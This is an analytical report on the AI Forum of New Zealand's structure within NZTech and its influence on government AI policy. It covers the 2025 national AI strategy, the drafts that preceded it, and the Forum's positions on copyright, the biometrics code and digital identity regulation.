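# The AI Forum of New Zealand and government AI policy: the national strategy, regulation and public-sector rules

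## What is the AI Forum, and how does it deal with government?

The Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand, usually called the AI Forum or the Forum, is an association of companies, public agencies, universities and individuals with an interest in artificial intelligence. It began in 2017 and gets most of its money from members' fees. It runs events, training and working groups, and tries to influence how ministers plan for AI, what rules they write for it and how public servants use it.

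New Zealand has no AI Act. The government relies on existing law and voluntary guidance, which it calls a light-touch approach. It published its first national AI strategy, *Investing with Confidence*, in July 2025, a year after the Forum published its own plan, the AI Blueprint. Officials can write strategies and guidance without a vote in Parliament, and they often ask outsiders for help. The Forum's everyday dealings with ministries therefore probably matter at least as much as its submissions to Parliament, and they are harder to trace.

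### A community inside NZTech

NZTech, the technology industry's association, set up the Forum as one of its "communities". Under AI Forum NZ's *Charter Document* (2018), which the NZTech board adopted on 24 October 2018, the Forum "does not have separate corporate existence and acts through NZTech". An organisation that joins the Forum becomes a member of NZTech, but its fees go only to Forum purposes. NZTech employs the Forum's executive director. An Executive Council, mostly elected by members, decides the Forum's policies, oversees its discretionary budget and creates its working groups, but it cannot sign contracts, borrow money or hire staff. The NZTech board can rewrite the charter or dissolve the Forum at any time.

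This still appears to be the position, although NZTech rebranded as Tech New Zealand in December 2025. *NZTech rebrands as Tech New Zealand, uniting groups* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that its 16 communities, including the Forum, operate within one legal entity, that each keeps its own governance, and that the legal name had yet to change. In Tech New Zealand's release (2025), the brand manager who led the work said the rebrand "doesn't change who we are". The Forum was still referring members to the charter when it called for council nominations that spring.

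### Members, money and leadership

The Forum had 255 members in June 2025, according to AI Forum NZ's *Member's Update* (2025). Businesses made up 75% of members, government 8% (about twenty public bodies), academia 5%, and individuals and NGOs 12%. The business members employed more than 110,000 people in total. Just over half of all members were in Auckland, and a quarter were in the Wellington region, where the ministries are.

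There are few newer membership figures. A copy of the Forum's profile on the website Populer gives "more than 280 members". The profile uses the Tech New Zealand name, so it probably dates from December 2025 or later, and growth of that size is plausible. AI Forum NZ's own membership page still gives the June 2025 percentages.

Under the charter, members pay an annual subscription and any entrance fee that applies. Events bring in ticket sales and sponsorship as well.

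The 2018 charter divides the council's fifteen seats by type of member:

| Type of member | Seats |
|---|---|
| Major corporates (above $75 million) | 6 |
| Other corporates | 2 |
| Small and medium businesses, including start-ups | 2 |
| Government | 2 |
| Education | 2 |
| Invited member | 1 |

In its call for nominations, AI Forum NZ (2025) also offered two seats for its Māori advisory panel, which the 2018 allocation did not include.

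Madeline Newman has been executive director since 2022, according to HRNZ's *Madeline Newman*. Her May 2026 presentation, *AI and our Human world* (Newman, 2026), named Mahsa McCauley of Auckland University of Technology as chair and Maria Mingallon of the engineering firm Mott MacDonald as deputy. The council included people from Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Air New Zealand, Deloitte, the telecoms company Spark and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. Some of these names may have changed since, because the council elects its chair each year after the annual meeting, which was in November in 2025. The chair has also come from business. Megan Tapsell, a head of technology at ANZ bank, took over the role shortly before 2020, according to NZTech's *Trio of NZ business women leading AI in NZ*.

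Volunteers in working groups do much of the writing. The two groups that matter most for policy cover AI governance and the AI Blueprint. In June 2025, Colby Raley of Microsoft chaired the governance group, which produces free toolkits for organisations adopting AI. Tom Maasland of the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts chaired the Blueprint group, with Albert Bifet, a professor at the University of Waikato, as deputy. Newman's presentation a year later listed nine working groups, up from seven, but didn't name chairs for these two. Raley was still on the council.

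### The Māori advisory panel

Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko is the Forum's Māori advisory panel. (The Forum itself has a similar Māori name, Te Kāhui Atamai Iahiko o Aotearoa.) The panel advises the Forum across its work to embed te ao Māori, the Māori world view, and examines how AI affects Māori. Data is a recurring concern. Many Māori regard their data and traditional knowledge as taonga, or treasures, and think AI could help spread that knowledge but could also cause them to lose control of it.

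The June 2025 update listed Maureen Crampton as the panel's chair on one page and Karaitiana Taiuru on another. In May 2026, Newman identified Taiuru as the chair. By then Crampton was on the Executive Council, listed under the iwi (tribe) Ngāti Kahu, alongside Riki Hollings of Ngāti Ranginui. The council seats matter because they carry votes, which an advisory panel alone does not have. But the panel advises the Forum, and a ministry that hears from the Forum has not consulted iwi by doing so.

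### Who does what in government

No single ministry or minister is in charge of AI. The ministers named below are from the *Ministerial List* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued in August 2026.

| Body | Work that bears on AI | Minister, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) | Wrote the national AI strategy | Penny Simmonds, Science, Innovation and Technology |
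| Public Service Commission | Home of the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), who leads AI use across the public service | Paul Goldsmith, Public Service and Digitising Government |
| Department of Internal Affairs | Home of the GCDO until April 2026; consulted on the digital strategy in 2021 | Brooke van Velden, Internal Affairs |
| Stats NZ | Developed and administers the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary code for agencies | Scott Simpson, Statistics |
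| Privacy Commissioner | Oversees privacy law, including its application to AI and biometrics | Independent; privacy law falls under Justice (Goldsmith) |

The GCDO's functions moved on 1 April 2026 from Internal Affairs, where older documents place the role, to a new unit of the Public Service Commission, the Government Digital Delivery Agency (2026). Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, is also the agency's chief executive. In November 2026 the commission proposed cutting the agency's permanent roles from 158 to 113 and shifting its work from delivering services towards advice and guidance, according to a union statement reported in NEWS WIRE's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026).

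Ministers take the larger decisions to Cabinet, usually in a Cabinet paper that officials draft and a minister signs. In the Public Service Commission's *Driving Down the Cost of Digital in Government*, for example, the minister asked a Cabinet committee to agree to the new agency and to the GCDO's move out of Internal Affairs. Once a paper like that is public, outsiders can see what the minister proposed and why.

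Several of these posts are about to change hands. New Zealand held a general election on 7 November 2026, and a month later the parties were still negotiating to form a government. Goldsmith and van Velden were due to leave office on 8 December, and colleagues from their own parties were to act in their place, according to 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026). The Labour Party had campaigned on creating a dedicated AI office, which would add another body to the table, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

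### How the Forum reaches officials

Submissions are the fullest record of the Forum's dealings with government. When an agency or parliamentary committee asks for comment, the Forum sends a written response that collates "the views of our membership", according to AI Forum NZ's *Publications* page. The Forum's list for 2018 to early 2023 includes submissions to Stats NZ on statistics law, to Internal Affairs on the digital strategy, to the Privacy Commissioner on biometrics, and to the environment and primary industries ministries on pricing farm emissions. Anyone can read what the Forum asked for, when and of whom. To judge whether a submission made a difference, a reader has to compare it with the earlier draft and the later decision.

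In its *NZ AI Forum Submission* (2021), signed by Tapsell, AI Forum NZ asked Internal Affairs to treat AI as a foundation of the whole digital strategy instead of a sub-item under economic growth. The Forum also mentioned that it was already "working with the New Zealand Government on establishing an AI Strategy", which suggests it had less formal contact with government as well. It endorsed NZTech's separate submission to the same consultation. Since the Forum has no legal existence apart from NZTech, a simple count of supporting submissions would count one legal entity twice.

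Letters to ministers are less dependable as evidence. In October 2018 the Forum wrote to the minister Kris Faafoi, arguing that copyright law put New Zealand businesses at a disadvantage, and it chose to publish that letter. To see others, a researcher would have to make a request under the Official Information Act.

The Forum has worked with government agencies on joint projects. MBIE credits the Forum as its partner on *New Zealand’s AI Ecosystem*, a map of organisations working with AI. Callaghan Innovation, then the government's innovation agency, worked with the Forum and Victoria University of Wellington on research into AI and productivity, which it described in *Why Aotearoa New Zealand needs an AI Activator*. Such credits are good evidence of collaboration, but they don't establish who wrote what or whose idea the project was.

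Targeted consultation is the least transparent channel. Officials approach a few chosen organisations without a public call for comment, and the only record may be one line in a Cabinet paper listing whom they talked to. Sometimes only the Forum's account is available. Newman's 2026 presentation, for instance, lists "industry engagement" for a $70 million government AI fund among the Forum's outputs. This shows that the Forum claims a role but gives little indication of how large it was.

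The Forum's events influence government more diffusely. Its annual summit drew more than 400 delegates in 2025. In the national strategy, on a page titled *New Zealand's state of play*, MBIE praised the summit for bringing policymakers together with researchers and innovators, and called the Forum the country's "leading AI peak body". Programmes and attendees' accounts survive, but there is no record of informal conversations with ministers' advisers. One such account, *Aotearoa AI Summit 2026 Notes* (Kennedy, 2026), reports the author's conclusion from the September 2026 meeting in Wellington that the country needs strategic policy now.

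Finally, some government agencies are members of the Forum and hold seats on its council. In turn, the expert panel that the Government Chief Digital Officer appointed on AI in the public service included Professor Michael Witbrock, whom the announcement described as an active member of the Forum's council. Member lists and appointment notices record these links, but not any discussions that result.

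### Can a body with these members be independent?

The AI Forum lobbies public agencies, and about twenty of them are paying members. Large sellers of AI are also members, and the Forum's charter reserves three times as many council seats for major corporates as for government.

The Forum sees its broad membership as its strength. AI Forum NZ's *Our Members* page lists regulators, investors, researchers, entrepreneurs and the interested public among those it brings together, and Newman describes the Forum as a trusted partner across industry, academia and government. A ministry can ask one organisation how banks, universities and start-ups are using AI, and a position that has to satisfy all of them is less likely to reflect only one company's wishes. Government's two seats are too few to carry a council vote, as are the six for major corporates. With the two seats for other corporates, the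 major corporates would have had eight of the original fifteen, a bare majority, but the two Māori panel seats remove that majority if the rest of the allocation still stands.

A council member's duties may conflict with a public servant's. The 2025 call for nominations lists council members' duties, which include representing the Forum to government, including through submissions, and being a "vocal advocate" for its work. AI Forum NZ's charter also requires elected members to be senior people with authority to act for their employer in Forum matters, so they do not sit as private individuals. Stats NZ's Emma MacDonald was on the council in May 2026. On paper, then, a public servant had a duty to advocate to government for a body that had earlier lobbied her own agency over its Algorithm Charter. She may well stay out of matters involving Stats NZ. The charter makes conflicts of interest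 with the objects of the Forum or NZTech grounds for discipline, but this does not address an official's divided duties.

The worry about vendors is more ordinary. Microsoft sells AI systems, and in 2025 one of its employees chaired the group that writes the Forum's advice on governing them. That created an opportunity to tilt the advice, but does not show that anyone did. A submission combines members' views into a single text, so a minister reading it cannot tell which members pushed for a given point or whether the government members stood aside. The Forum could remove most of this doubt by naming the drafters of each submission and any members who recused themselves.

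## What did the Forum do to bring about a national AI strategy?

The Forum wanted a national AI strategy from its first year, but didn't get one until eight years later. It argued for one in a 2018 report, *Shaping a Future New Zealand*, and again in a 2019 roadmap for AI adoption. In 2021 it helped officials with a strategy that was never published, and in 2024 it wrote its own.

### The first attempt

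The Forum was MBIE's named partner on the 2021 project. The AI Forum's *Introducing Aotearoa's proposed AI cornerstones* is a summary that MBIE supplied ahead of industry roundtables on 12 May. The roundtables were almost certainly held in 2021, because the Forum was describing the six cornerstones as current work in November of that year. In the summary, MBIE proposed a working vision of "people centred, inclusive and ethical AI". It wanted citizens who understood AI, stable research funding and strong public trust. It grouped the work into six "cornerstones" and asked the roundtables whether these were the right ones and what should come first in each. An action plan with timelines was to follow.

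MBIE took its definition of AI from the Forum, and the Forum also borrowed from MBIE. The Forum's November 2021 submission on the Digital Strategy explained the cornerstones in nearly the same sentence as MBIE had, including the words "we have called them". It is hard to tell from this which of them came up with which ideas, but the two were clearly working from shared text.

The planned AI strategy was part of an "industry transformation plan" for digital technology, so the Digital Strategy placed AI under growth. The change the Forum asked for would have placed AI under trust and inclusion as well.

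No AI strategy came of this, and it isn't clear why. The Forum held an "AI Strategy Reboot" workshop in September 2023 (AI Forum, 2025), so even before the October election it had evidently concluded that the first effort needed restarting. The change of government after the election therefore doesn't explain the failure.

### The AI Blueprint

The Forum published a paper on the reboot in December 2023. By May 2024 its council had decided that the goals were too modest, and participants at an invitation-only workshop in Auckland agreed. The Forum's resulting *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* (2024) set out a vision of New Zealand in 2030 as a "world-leading hub for responsible AI innovation".

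The Forum suggested some measures of success. New Zealand would rise from 49th to the top 30 in the consultancy Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, and from 36th to the top 25 in the Global AI Index. It would also move from 26th to the top ten for productivity among OECD countries using AI. (The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy democracies.) The productivity goal looks the least realistic, since so much besides AI affects it.

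The plan has four "pillars": trying out new uses of AI, scaling up the ones that work, helping organisations adopt AI while managing the risks, and training people. It covers six sectors, which the Forum chose in consultation with the government: agriculture, construction (with architecture and engineering), the creative industries, education, the environment and health. Sector leads wrote up what workshop participants wanted. The Forum warned that these were not a full list of its own recommendations, so they are better evidence of what people in each sector asked for than of agreed Forum policy.

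The Forum's main proposal for carrying this out was a "Strategic Statement of Intent", in which an organisation would set out its current and planned AI work. The first signatories were to include AWS, Google, Microsoft, Datacom, the dairy company Fonterra and Spark. The Forum told ministers that the statements would create momentum "without requiring significant government investment". This suited a government short of money, but it was hard to reconcile with sector reports that asked for substantial public investment.

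The government's work was already under way when the Forum published the Blueprint, as Cabinet had agreed on a strategic approach to AI a month earlier, in June 2024. The Forum wrote that it intended the Blueprint to align with official principles and a roadmap then being developed.

### How the government wrote its strategy

Officials began discussing the strategy in late 2024 and did most of the drafting between February and June 2025, according to MBIE's (2025) reply to an Official Information Act request from Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington. The Forum was involved by January 2025, when its *AI Blueprint 2025 Update* (2025) listed supporting the government in developing the strategy among the Forum's achievements.

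In February 2025, the Forum also updated the pillars of its Blueprint to fit "the government's current thinking" more closely, according to its *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa Working Group* page. Later similarities between the Blueprint and the government's plan are therefore weak evidence that the government copied the Forum.

In April the science minister, Shane Reti, had officials consult selected universities, research institutes, companies and industry bodies on a draft. Reti reported the results in a June Cabinet paper, *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). Those consulted broadly agreed that the country needed a strategy, but many wanted the government to do more, through "more intensive policy development" and investment in national capabilities and infrastructure.

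Reti devoted one paragraph to the Forum, writing that it had provided "a range of views reflecting its diverse membership", including those of its Māori panel, and that its response was positive on balance. Reti did not say whether the Forum was among the many who wanted more intervention. The Forum's own feedback, dated 23 April, would show whether it was. MBIE told Lensen that the Forum was comfortable with the feedback's release, but the same letter lists it as withheld on privacy grounds, which may mean only that MBIE removed people's names. The letter lists the Māori panel's feedback, dated 20 April, as released in full.

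The Forum's members differ widely, so sending a range of views is honest, but it also lets a minister pick the ones that suit the policy.

Government agencies also commented. MBIE used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the feedback, and Rae (2025), a manager at the ministry, wrote that staff had checked the results against the originals. MBIE (2025) released a Copilot summary that apparently covers the agencies' feedback. According to this summary, respondents were supportive but thought the strategy was "not ambitious enough". Their requests included measurable outcomes, success indicators and regular reviews.

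The Cabinet paper also shows that Reti hoped a strategy would improve New Zealand's standing in international AI indices. New Zealand was the only OECD country without a strategy, and it ranked 40th of 188 in the Government AI Readiness Index. Many such indices check whether a country has a strategy, so publishing one would help by itself. Reti proposed a light-touch approach and told Cabinet that the strategy had no immediate financial implications. Any activity would be funded from existing budgets or through separate funding decisions.

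### What changed before publication

Two drafts that MBIE gave Lensen show that the Forum was much more prominent in the strategy in May than in the version the government published on 8 July.

The April draft of MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* credited the Forum and its Blueprint with progress towards a strategic approach. Officials kept that credit in the May draft (2025) and put the Forum's 2030 vision at the front, above any statement of the government's own. The next quotation came from Albert Bifet of the Forum's Blueprint group, on behalf of the AI Researchers Association.

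The published version, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a different document in many respects:

| Item | May 2025 draft | Published strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The Forum's 2030 vision, with two other quotations | Foreword by Reti |
| AI Blueprint | Named as earlier progress to build on | Absent |
| Description of the Forum | "Peak AI body", with a summary of its work | Over 230 member organisations; host of the annual summit |
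| Forum's AI governance website | In a list of recommended toolkits | Absent |
| Forum's research | Survey in which 96% of employers reported efficiency gains | Absent |
| Map of AI organisations | Full page, with credit to the Forum for maintaining it | Absent (MBIE has a version on its website) |
| Structure | Five principles from the OECD, plus public services and healthcare | Barriers to AI uptake, with an action for each |
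| Timetable | Actions by responsible agency, to 2027 and beyond | Absent |
| Success indicators | Four | None |
| Review | Refresh of the actions in 2026 | None |

The published document probably dropped the "peak body" label by mistake, since its phrase "New Zealand's leading AI, the AI Forum New Zealand" is missing a noun and MBIE's web version has the full description. The other cuts look deliberate. The published reference list includes work by Microsoft, Google, Datacom and Spark, but nothing by the Forum.

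Losing the indicators matters more for policy than losing the credit. Officials had planned to track AI research under the research and development tax incentive, businesses' use of AI, enrolments in relevant courses, and the country's place in the Government AI Readiness Index. The Forum's Blueprint had proposed the same index as a measure. The April draft included neither the indicators nor the 2026 refresh. MBIE added both during consultation, perhaps because people had asked for them, but they were gone by July.

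Much of the rewriting seems to have happened very late. In the June Cabinet paper, Reti still described a strategy framed around the five OECD principles, with a title close to the draft's, and sought authority for only "further, minor amendments". Cabinet's decision is dated 30 June, eight days before publication.

MBIE's letters to Lensen give no reason for the changes. A simple explanation is that someone wanted a shorter document with one message for business, and that critics could have held the government to a timetable and targets. The changes don't look like a snub to the Forum in particular, since the researchers' quotations and most of the healthcare section were also cut.

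### What the Blueprint's sectors asked for and got

Set against the main requests in the AI Forum's sector reports, the actions in MBIE's published strategy look thin:

| Sector | Main requests in the Blueprint | Closest match in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Joint investment in rural internet; training for farm advisers; a national body for data and cybersecurity | Examples of successful companies, but no action |
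| Construction | A national "digital twin" (a shared virtual model of infrastructure); government-led data standards | None |
| Creative industries | Updated intellectual property rules; a sandbox for supervised trials; centres of excellence | A promise to monitor international developments |
| Education | A national taskforce; AI throughout the curriculum; teacher training | General funding for tertiary study |
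| Environment | Open data; computing power for language models; immigration rules that retain talent | An easier visa for investors |
| Health | An independent working group; rules for access to health data | A joint research programme with Singapore |

Outside the sector reports, some of what the Forum wanted overlapped with what the government did. The Forum wanted more help with responsible adoption, and MBIE issued guidance for businesses alongside the strategy. It also wanted programmes to attract investment, and the government was setting up an agency, Invest New Zealand, to do this.

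The strategy includes large sums, but little of the money is for AI. Budget 2025 provided $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, $64 million for science, technology and other priority subjects, and $111 million to support enrolments, all of it general education funding. A $71 million investment in advanced technology was for superconductors, magnets and similar fields. The only AI programme with its own budget was a $12 million research programme with Singapore on healthy ageing, which the government had announced in 2024.

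The two plans also set different goals for the country. In the Blueprint, the Forum warned against New Zealanders "becoming mere consumers of technology developed for overseas audiences", and the creative sector wanted funding to build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build products. The government chose to concentrate on adoption, arguing that foundation models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that a small country gains more by applying other people's models well. That is reasonable, and the strategy leaves room for research and niche products, but it gives up much of what the Forum meant by a world-leading hub.

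### How people received it

In its statement, the AI Forum welcomed the strategy as a "stake in the ground" and a first step. It said the lack of a strategy had risked inconsistent responses across government and industry, and hoped the next steps would include accessibility, education and retraining. It did not complain about the missing targets or money, or about the disappearance of the Forum's Blueprint.

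Mace (2025), in *Govt's AI 'strategy' is nothing of the sort, says tech sector*, reported blunter criticism from other leading industry figures, who objected to the lack of specifics and measurable goals. One former policy adviser thought the document didn't deserve to be called a strategy. These critics wanted much the same things that officials had put into the May draft.

Academics had other objections. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, Lensen called the strategy "worryingly light on the ethical and societal issues of AI" and argued that principles could not replace clear legislation and well-resourced enforcement. Collin Bjork of Massey University called it "a bit of a 'nothing burger'" because it mostly pointed to policies and investments already under way. The comparison with the Blueprint largely supports Bjork on that point. Adrian Clark of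 the University of Canterbury was more favourable. He thought the focus on adoption was sensible for generative AI, but believed New Zealand could still compete in other kinds of AI research and wanted more detail on ethics and jobs.

Lensen also pointed out that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi (Te Tiriti), the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Karaitiana Taiuru, who chairs the Forum's Māori panel and disclosed this role, took a different view in the same collection. He acknowledged that Te Tiriti did not have its own heading, but counted "tens of references" to Māori, Māori data and cultural considerations across the strategy documents. He thought these gave Māori fair consideration, and that other laws protected Māori rights anyway.

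Taiuru's remark makes most sense if it covers both the strategy and the business guidance, because the word "Māori" appears fewer than ten times in the strategy. Later that month, in his slides for *AI and data governance* (Taiuru, 2025), he noted without further comment that the strategy mentioned neither Te Tiriti nor the principles of Māori data sovereignty, the idea that Māori should control data about themselves. He and Lensen agreed about what was missing but disagreed about how much it mattered.

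The published text is also more cautious on Māori interests than the May draft. In the draft, MBIE wrote that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, was developing policy to ensure that the benefits of commercialising Māori cultural property flowed back to Māori. In the final version, Te Puni Kōkiri is "exploring ways" to support appropriate use and prevent misappropriation.

### Since the strategy

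In May 2026 the Forum published an updated version of its own plan, *AI Blueprint for Aotearoa* (2026). The goal is for New Zealand to be a "global leader for innovative, responsible and inclusive AI" by 2030. The update added two areas of work. "Social licence" covers public trust, including a baseline measure of it and better public understanding of AI. "Sustainable AI" covers energy use, economic resilience and national control of the technology. Agriculture no longer seems to be a focus area, because Newman's *AI in a Human World* (2026) lists the two new areas and the other five original sectors but not agriculture.

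The Forum also raised social licence with the government. Marcus's Official Information Act request, *AI Forum Sub-Committee on Social License*, cites a briefing that Reti's office received in March 2026 for a meeting with a Forum sub-committee on the subject. This shows that the Forum had access to the minister, but not what resulted from it.

By the Forum's summit in September 2026, impatience with the government's approach was growing. According to Kennedy, the summit's key messages were that the light-touch approach "isn't working" and that New Zealand could still become a trusted middle-sized player. She heard repeated calls for national leadership like Australia's. Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, was one of the first speakers. He criticised the lack of a strategic vision for AI in the public service and was about to release his party's own AI plan.

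This is one attendee's reading of an event held two months before an election, and the Forum did not adopt it as a position. But the Forum chose the programme, and the mood was far less welcoming than the Forum's own response fourteen months earlier.

Officials had tentatively planned a refresh for 2026, which would have been the obvious time to respond. There was no sign of one by early December, and the published strategy does not require anyone to produce it.

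## What has the Forum asked for on regulation?

The Forum has asked government to loosen some laws and tighten others. It doesn't seem to have said publicly whether New Zealand should have an AI Act. It can look like an opponent of AI regulation because large AI companies are among its members, it helped with a light-touch national strategy, and its parent, NZTech, has campaigned against new rules.

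### Regulation in the Blueprint

In its 2024 Blueprint, the AI Forum called for "appropriate guardrails to ensure AI is developed and used fairly, safely and responsibly". It did not specify whether those guardrails should be laws, voluntary standards or both, so the call is compatible with either relying on existing law or passing an AI Act. Newman's launch statement, in the AI Forum's *AI Blueprint For Aotearoa Launched*, was about the plan's ambitions and priority sectors.

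The sector reports are more specific, and they mostly favour more regulation. The health group wanted "comprehensive principles-based regulations" for AI in public and private healthcare. Developers would have to make decision-support systems transparent, interpretable and open to audit. The construction group wanted government-led standards for AI and data, and the environment group thought robust regulatory frameworks would help attract investment. These views don't commit the Forum, but it probably would not have published them without comment if it firmly preferred to rely on existing law.

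The 2026 Blueprint is also hard to classify as for or against more regulation. In it, the Forum described New Zealand as "high-use, low-trust" and promised to support "inclusive, responsible governance and regulation" so that people could innovate "without unnecessary barriers". It also said that physical AI, such as robots, raised urgent questions about standards and regulation. Elsewhere, the Forum has wanted companies, as well as public agencies, to take on the commitments in the Algorithm Charter.

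Taiuru came closer to defending existing law in his July 2025 comments to the Science Media Centre on legal protections for Māori, but he was giving his own view.

### Copyright

The Forum wanted a looser copyright law. To train an AI model, developers usually copy large amounts of text, images or other data, much of it under copyright. New Zealand's "fair dealing" rules allow copying without permission only for certain purposes, and are narrower than the American "fair use" doctrine.

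In the AI Forum's *New Zealand Copyright Review*, an October 2018 letter to Faafoi, then executive director Ben Reid asked for a specific fair dealing exception for data mining and machine learning. It might cover, for example, any use that "does not undermine the market for the original product".

Reid's main concern was legal uncertainty. Some uses might already be lawful, while others broke the law but went unchallenged, and many organisations might be infringing without knowing it. Firms that could choose where to do their research might go to Singapore, Israel or the United States. Reid relied partly on a Deloitte report, apparently written for Google, which found that New Zealand law did not permit machine learning that needed access to large amounts of copyright material.

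The request was more modest in 2018 than it would be now. Reid's examples were a company that extracted data from scanned documents, one that applied AI to energy and one that analysed satellite images. None obviously competes with authors or musicians. Generative models can produce work that competes with theirs, so the Forum's market test might exclude much of the training that AI companies now want to do.

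In *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works*, Sims, a professor of commercial law at the University of Auckland, argues that creators should be paid because authors and publishers lose the chance to sell licences if AI companies can copy freely. In the American case *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge accepted that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use. Anthropic paid US$1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies. Sims thinks that the fair use ruling neglected the potential market for licences, and that Anthropic's conduct would be very unlikely to count as fair dealing in New Zealand. Australia and the UK considered data-mining exceptions but backed down after strong opposition from creative workers.

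The Forum has also published a version of the creators' case. Its 2024 creative industries group, which represented bodies such as Copyright NZ and the music rights organisation APRA, asked for "strong and dynamic IP regulation" and proposed a catalogue of creative datasets available for licensing. Reid's exception would have let developers use some of the same kinds of material without a licence. The Forum doesn't appear to have reconciled the two positions.

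New Zealand still has no exception of the kind Reid wanted, and official thinking has moved towards creators' interests. Reti's June 2025 Cabinet paper noted that consultation on the government's cultural strategy had emphasised protecting intellectual property from AI. MBIE had listed a "potential review of copyright policy" in its April draft of the AI strategy. Sims points out that the ministry accepted in its July 2025 guidance for businesses that fair payment could support the creation of new works.

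Cabinet has since asked the commerce minister to report by 31 March 2027 on a possible copyright framework for generative AI. The minister could still recommend an exception, but eight years after the Forum's letter, the debate is mostly about whether and how AI companies should pay.

### Biometrics

Biometric systems identify or categorise people using information about their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces or voices. In 2022 the Privacy Commissioner asked whether New Zealand needed more regulation of these systems. The Forum and NZTech both responded, and each opened its argument with the same sentence about convenience, efficiency and security.

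The AI Forum and NZTech then took different positions on biometric data. The AI Forum wrote that organisations using it "need to be transparent, inclusive and accurate" to earn people's trust. NZTech agreed that people's biometric information needed protection, but wrote that "we don't believe further regulation is the answer" and asked for non-legislative measures instead.

The identical sentence suggests that the Forum and NZTech worked from a common draft. If so, the Forum probably chose not to open with NZTech's objection, and NZTech's position is a poor guide to the Forum's. That doesn't mean the Forum supports regulation, since a voluntary code can also include transparency measures.

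NZTech went much further in 2024, after the Privacy Commissioner consulted on a draft code in April and May. Its chief executive, Graeme Muller, wrote an open letter, *Plea for Intervention with the Office of the Privacy Commission* (2024), dated 6 August. He asked four ministers, the chair of Parliament's Regulations Review Committee and the head of the prime minister's department to use their influence to pause the work. This was an unusually strong request because the Commissioner is independent of ministers.

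Muller argued that a proposed ban on collecting biometric samples by web scraping (automated copying from websites) might stop developers from training models on online photos and videos. He wrote that this "would cripple New Zealand's AI industry". He also objected that the draft had no consent exception for collecting health information, which could affect wearable fitness devices. He thought the definitions were so broad that a car's accelerator sensor might count as inferring the driver's intention.

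The accelerator example is far-fetched, but the complaint about definitions had some merit. When the Commissioner consulted on a revised draft, respondents found the definitions simpler and clearer.

Muller listed the Forum among the 24 associations NZTech represents, but he alone signed the letter and did not attribute any of its arguments to the Forum.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Summary of submissions* (2025) shows which of NZTech's objections the final code met:

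| NZTech's objection in August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| The draft restricts web scraping | The Commissioner dropped the restriction from the December 2024 draft |
| It covers categorising people as well as identifying them | The code still covers both, with clearer exclusions |
| It applies to every industry | Unchanged |
| The work should pause for more talks with industry | The Commissioner consulted again from December 2024 to March 2025, then issued the code |

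NZTech therefore got the change that mattered most for training AI, but didn't stop the code. The timing suggests its letter may have had some effect, but the Commissioner was also considering other responses to the first draft, so the letter may have made little difference.

The second consultation drew 146 submissions, 97 of them from members of the public, nearly all of whom were worried about biometrics or opposed to it. Organisations won a later start, a longer transition and more room for trials.

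The code took effect on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Organisations must weigh a system's benefits against its privacy risks, including its effects on Māori, before adopting it. They must also tell people whether there is an alternative and how to complain, which makes part of the transparency the Forum recommended in 2022 a legal duty.

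### Digital identity and official statistics

The Forum gave its fullest account of how to regulate in a submission to the Department of Internal Affairs on the Digital Identity Services Trust Framework. Under the framework, the government accredits services that help people prove who they are online. The Forum strongly supported the department's preferred options for a second set of regulations and suggested additions.

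All providers would meet a standard baseline, and riskier providers would face closer oversight. The Forum supported a standard process for renewing accreditation but also wanted continuous monitoring. It endorsed five levels of assurance, including a separate one for biometrics. Because biometric systems can be biased, it also wanted fairness and inclusivity written into the rules as values.

The Forum called this "proportionate regulation", which is close to the government's own language, and it wanted to spare small providers unnecessary compliance work. But continuous monitoring would add to the rules. The submission is better evidence that the Forum favours risk-based regulation than that it favours minimal regulation. It is weaker evidence of the Forum's influence, because the department could have adopted most of these options without the Forum's encouragement.

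On 21 December 2021, the Forum also published its submission on the Data and Statistics Bill. It offered to speak to Parliament's Governance and Administration Committee about it. The bill became the Data and Statistics Act 2022. Taiuru has since cited the act's Treaty clause as one of the protections that apply to Māori data.

### The June 2024 Cabinet decision

The government settled its approach to AI law in June 2024, when Cabinet agreed to a paper by Judith Collins, then the science minister. Collins released the paper on 25 July, a day after the Forum published its Blueprint, according to *From innovation to implementation* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024). The published Blueprint can't have prompted the decision, although the Forum may have spoken to officials earlier.

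In a passage quoted in Simpson Grierson's *AI regulation NZ walks a tightrope*, Collins wrote that regulatory intervention "should only be considered to unlock innovation or address acute risks". Even then, she preferred existing mechanisms, flexible tools and international work to a standalone AI Act. The flexible tools could include industry codes, technical standards, audit requirements and voluntary guidance.

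Collins gave several reasons, which the law firm Buddle Findlay set out in *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI*. New Zealand was behind its peers in adopting AI, and businesses lacked confidence and capability. Privacy, consumer protection and human rights law already applied, whatever technology a business used. Collins also didn't want to legislate on the basis of "speculative harm", and worried that a broad AI law might reduce productivity and innovation.

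The law firm Buddle Findlay identified a weakness in this reasoning. Collins cited a survey of small businesses in which 78% of New Zealand respondents worried that AI was outpacing regulation, and she took this as a sign that mistrust was holding back adoption. She did not explain how promoting adoption with little new regulation would reassure people who already thought there was too little. Another law firm, Duncan Cotterill, warned in *New Zealand’s Regulatory Approach to AI and Steps NZ Businesses Should Take* that it was unclear how existing laws applied to AI.

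In the June 2025 paper, Reti went further than Collins had a year earlier, asking Cabinet to commit to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". The government would still amend legislation where AI caused unintended problems.

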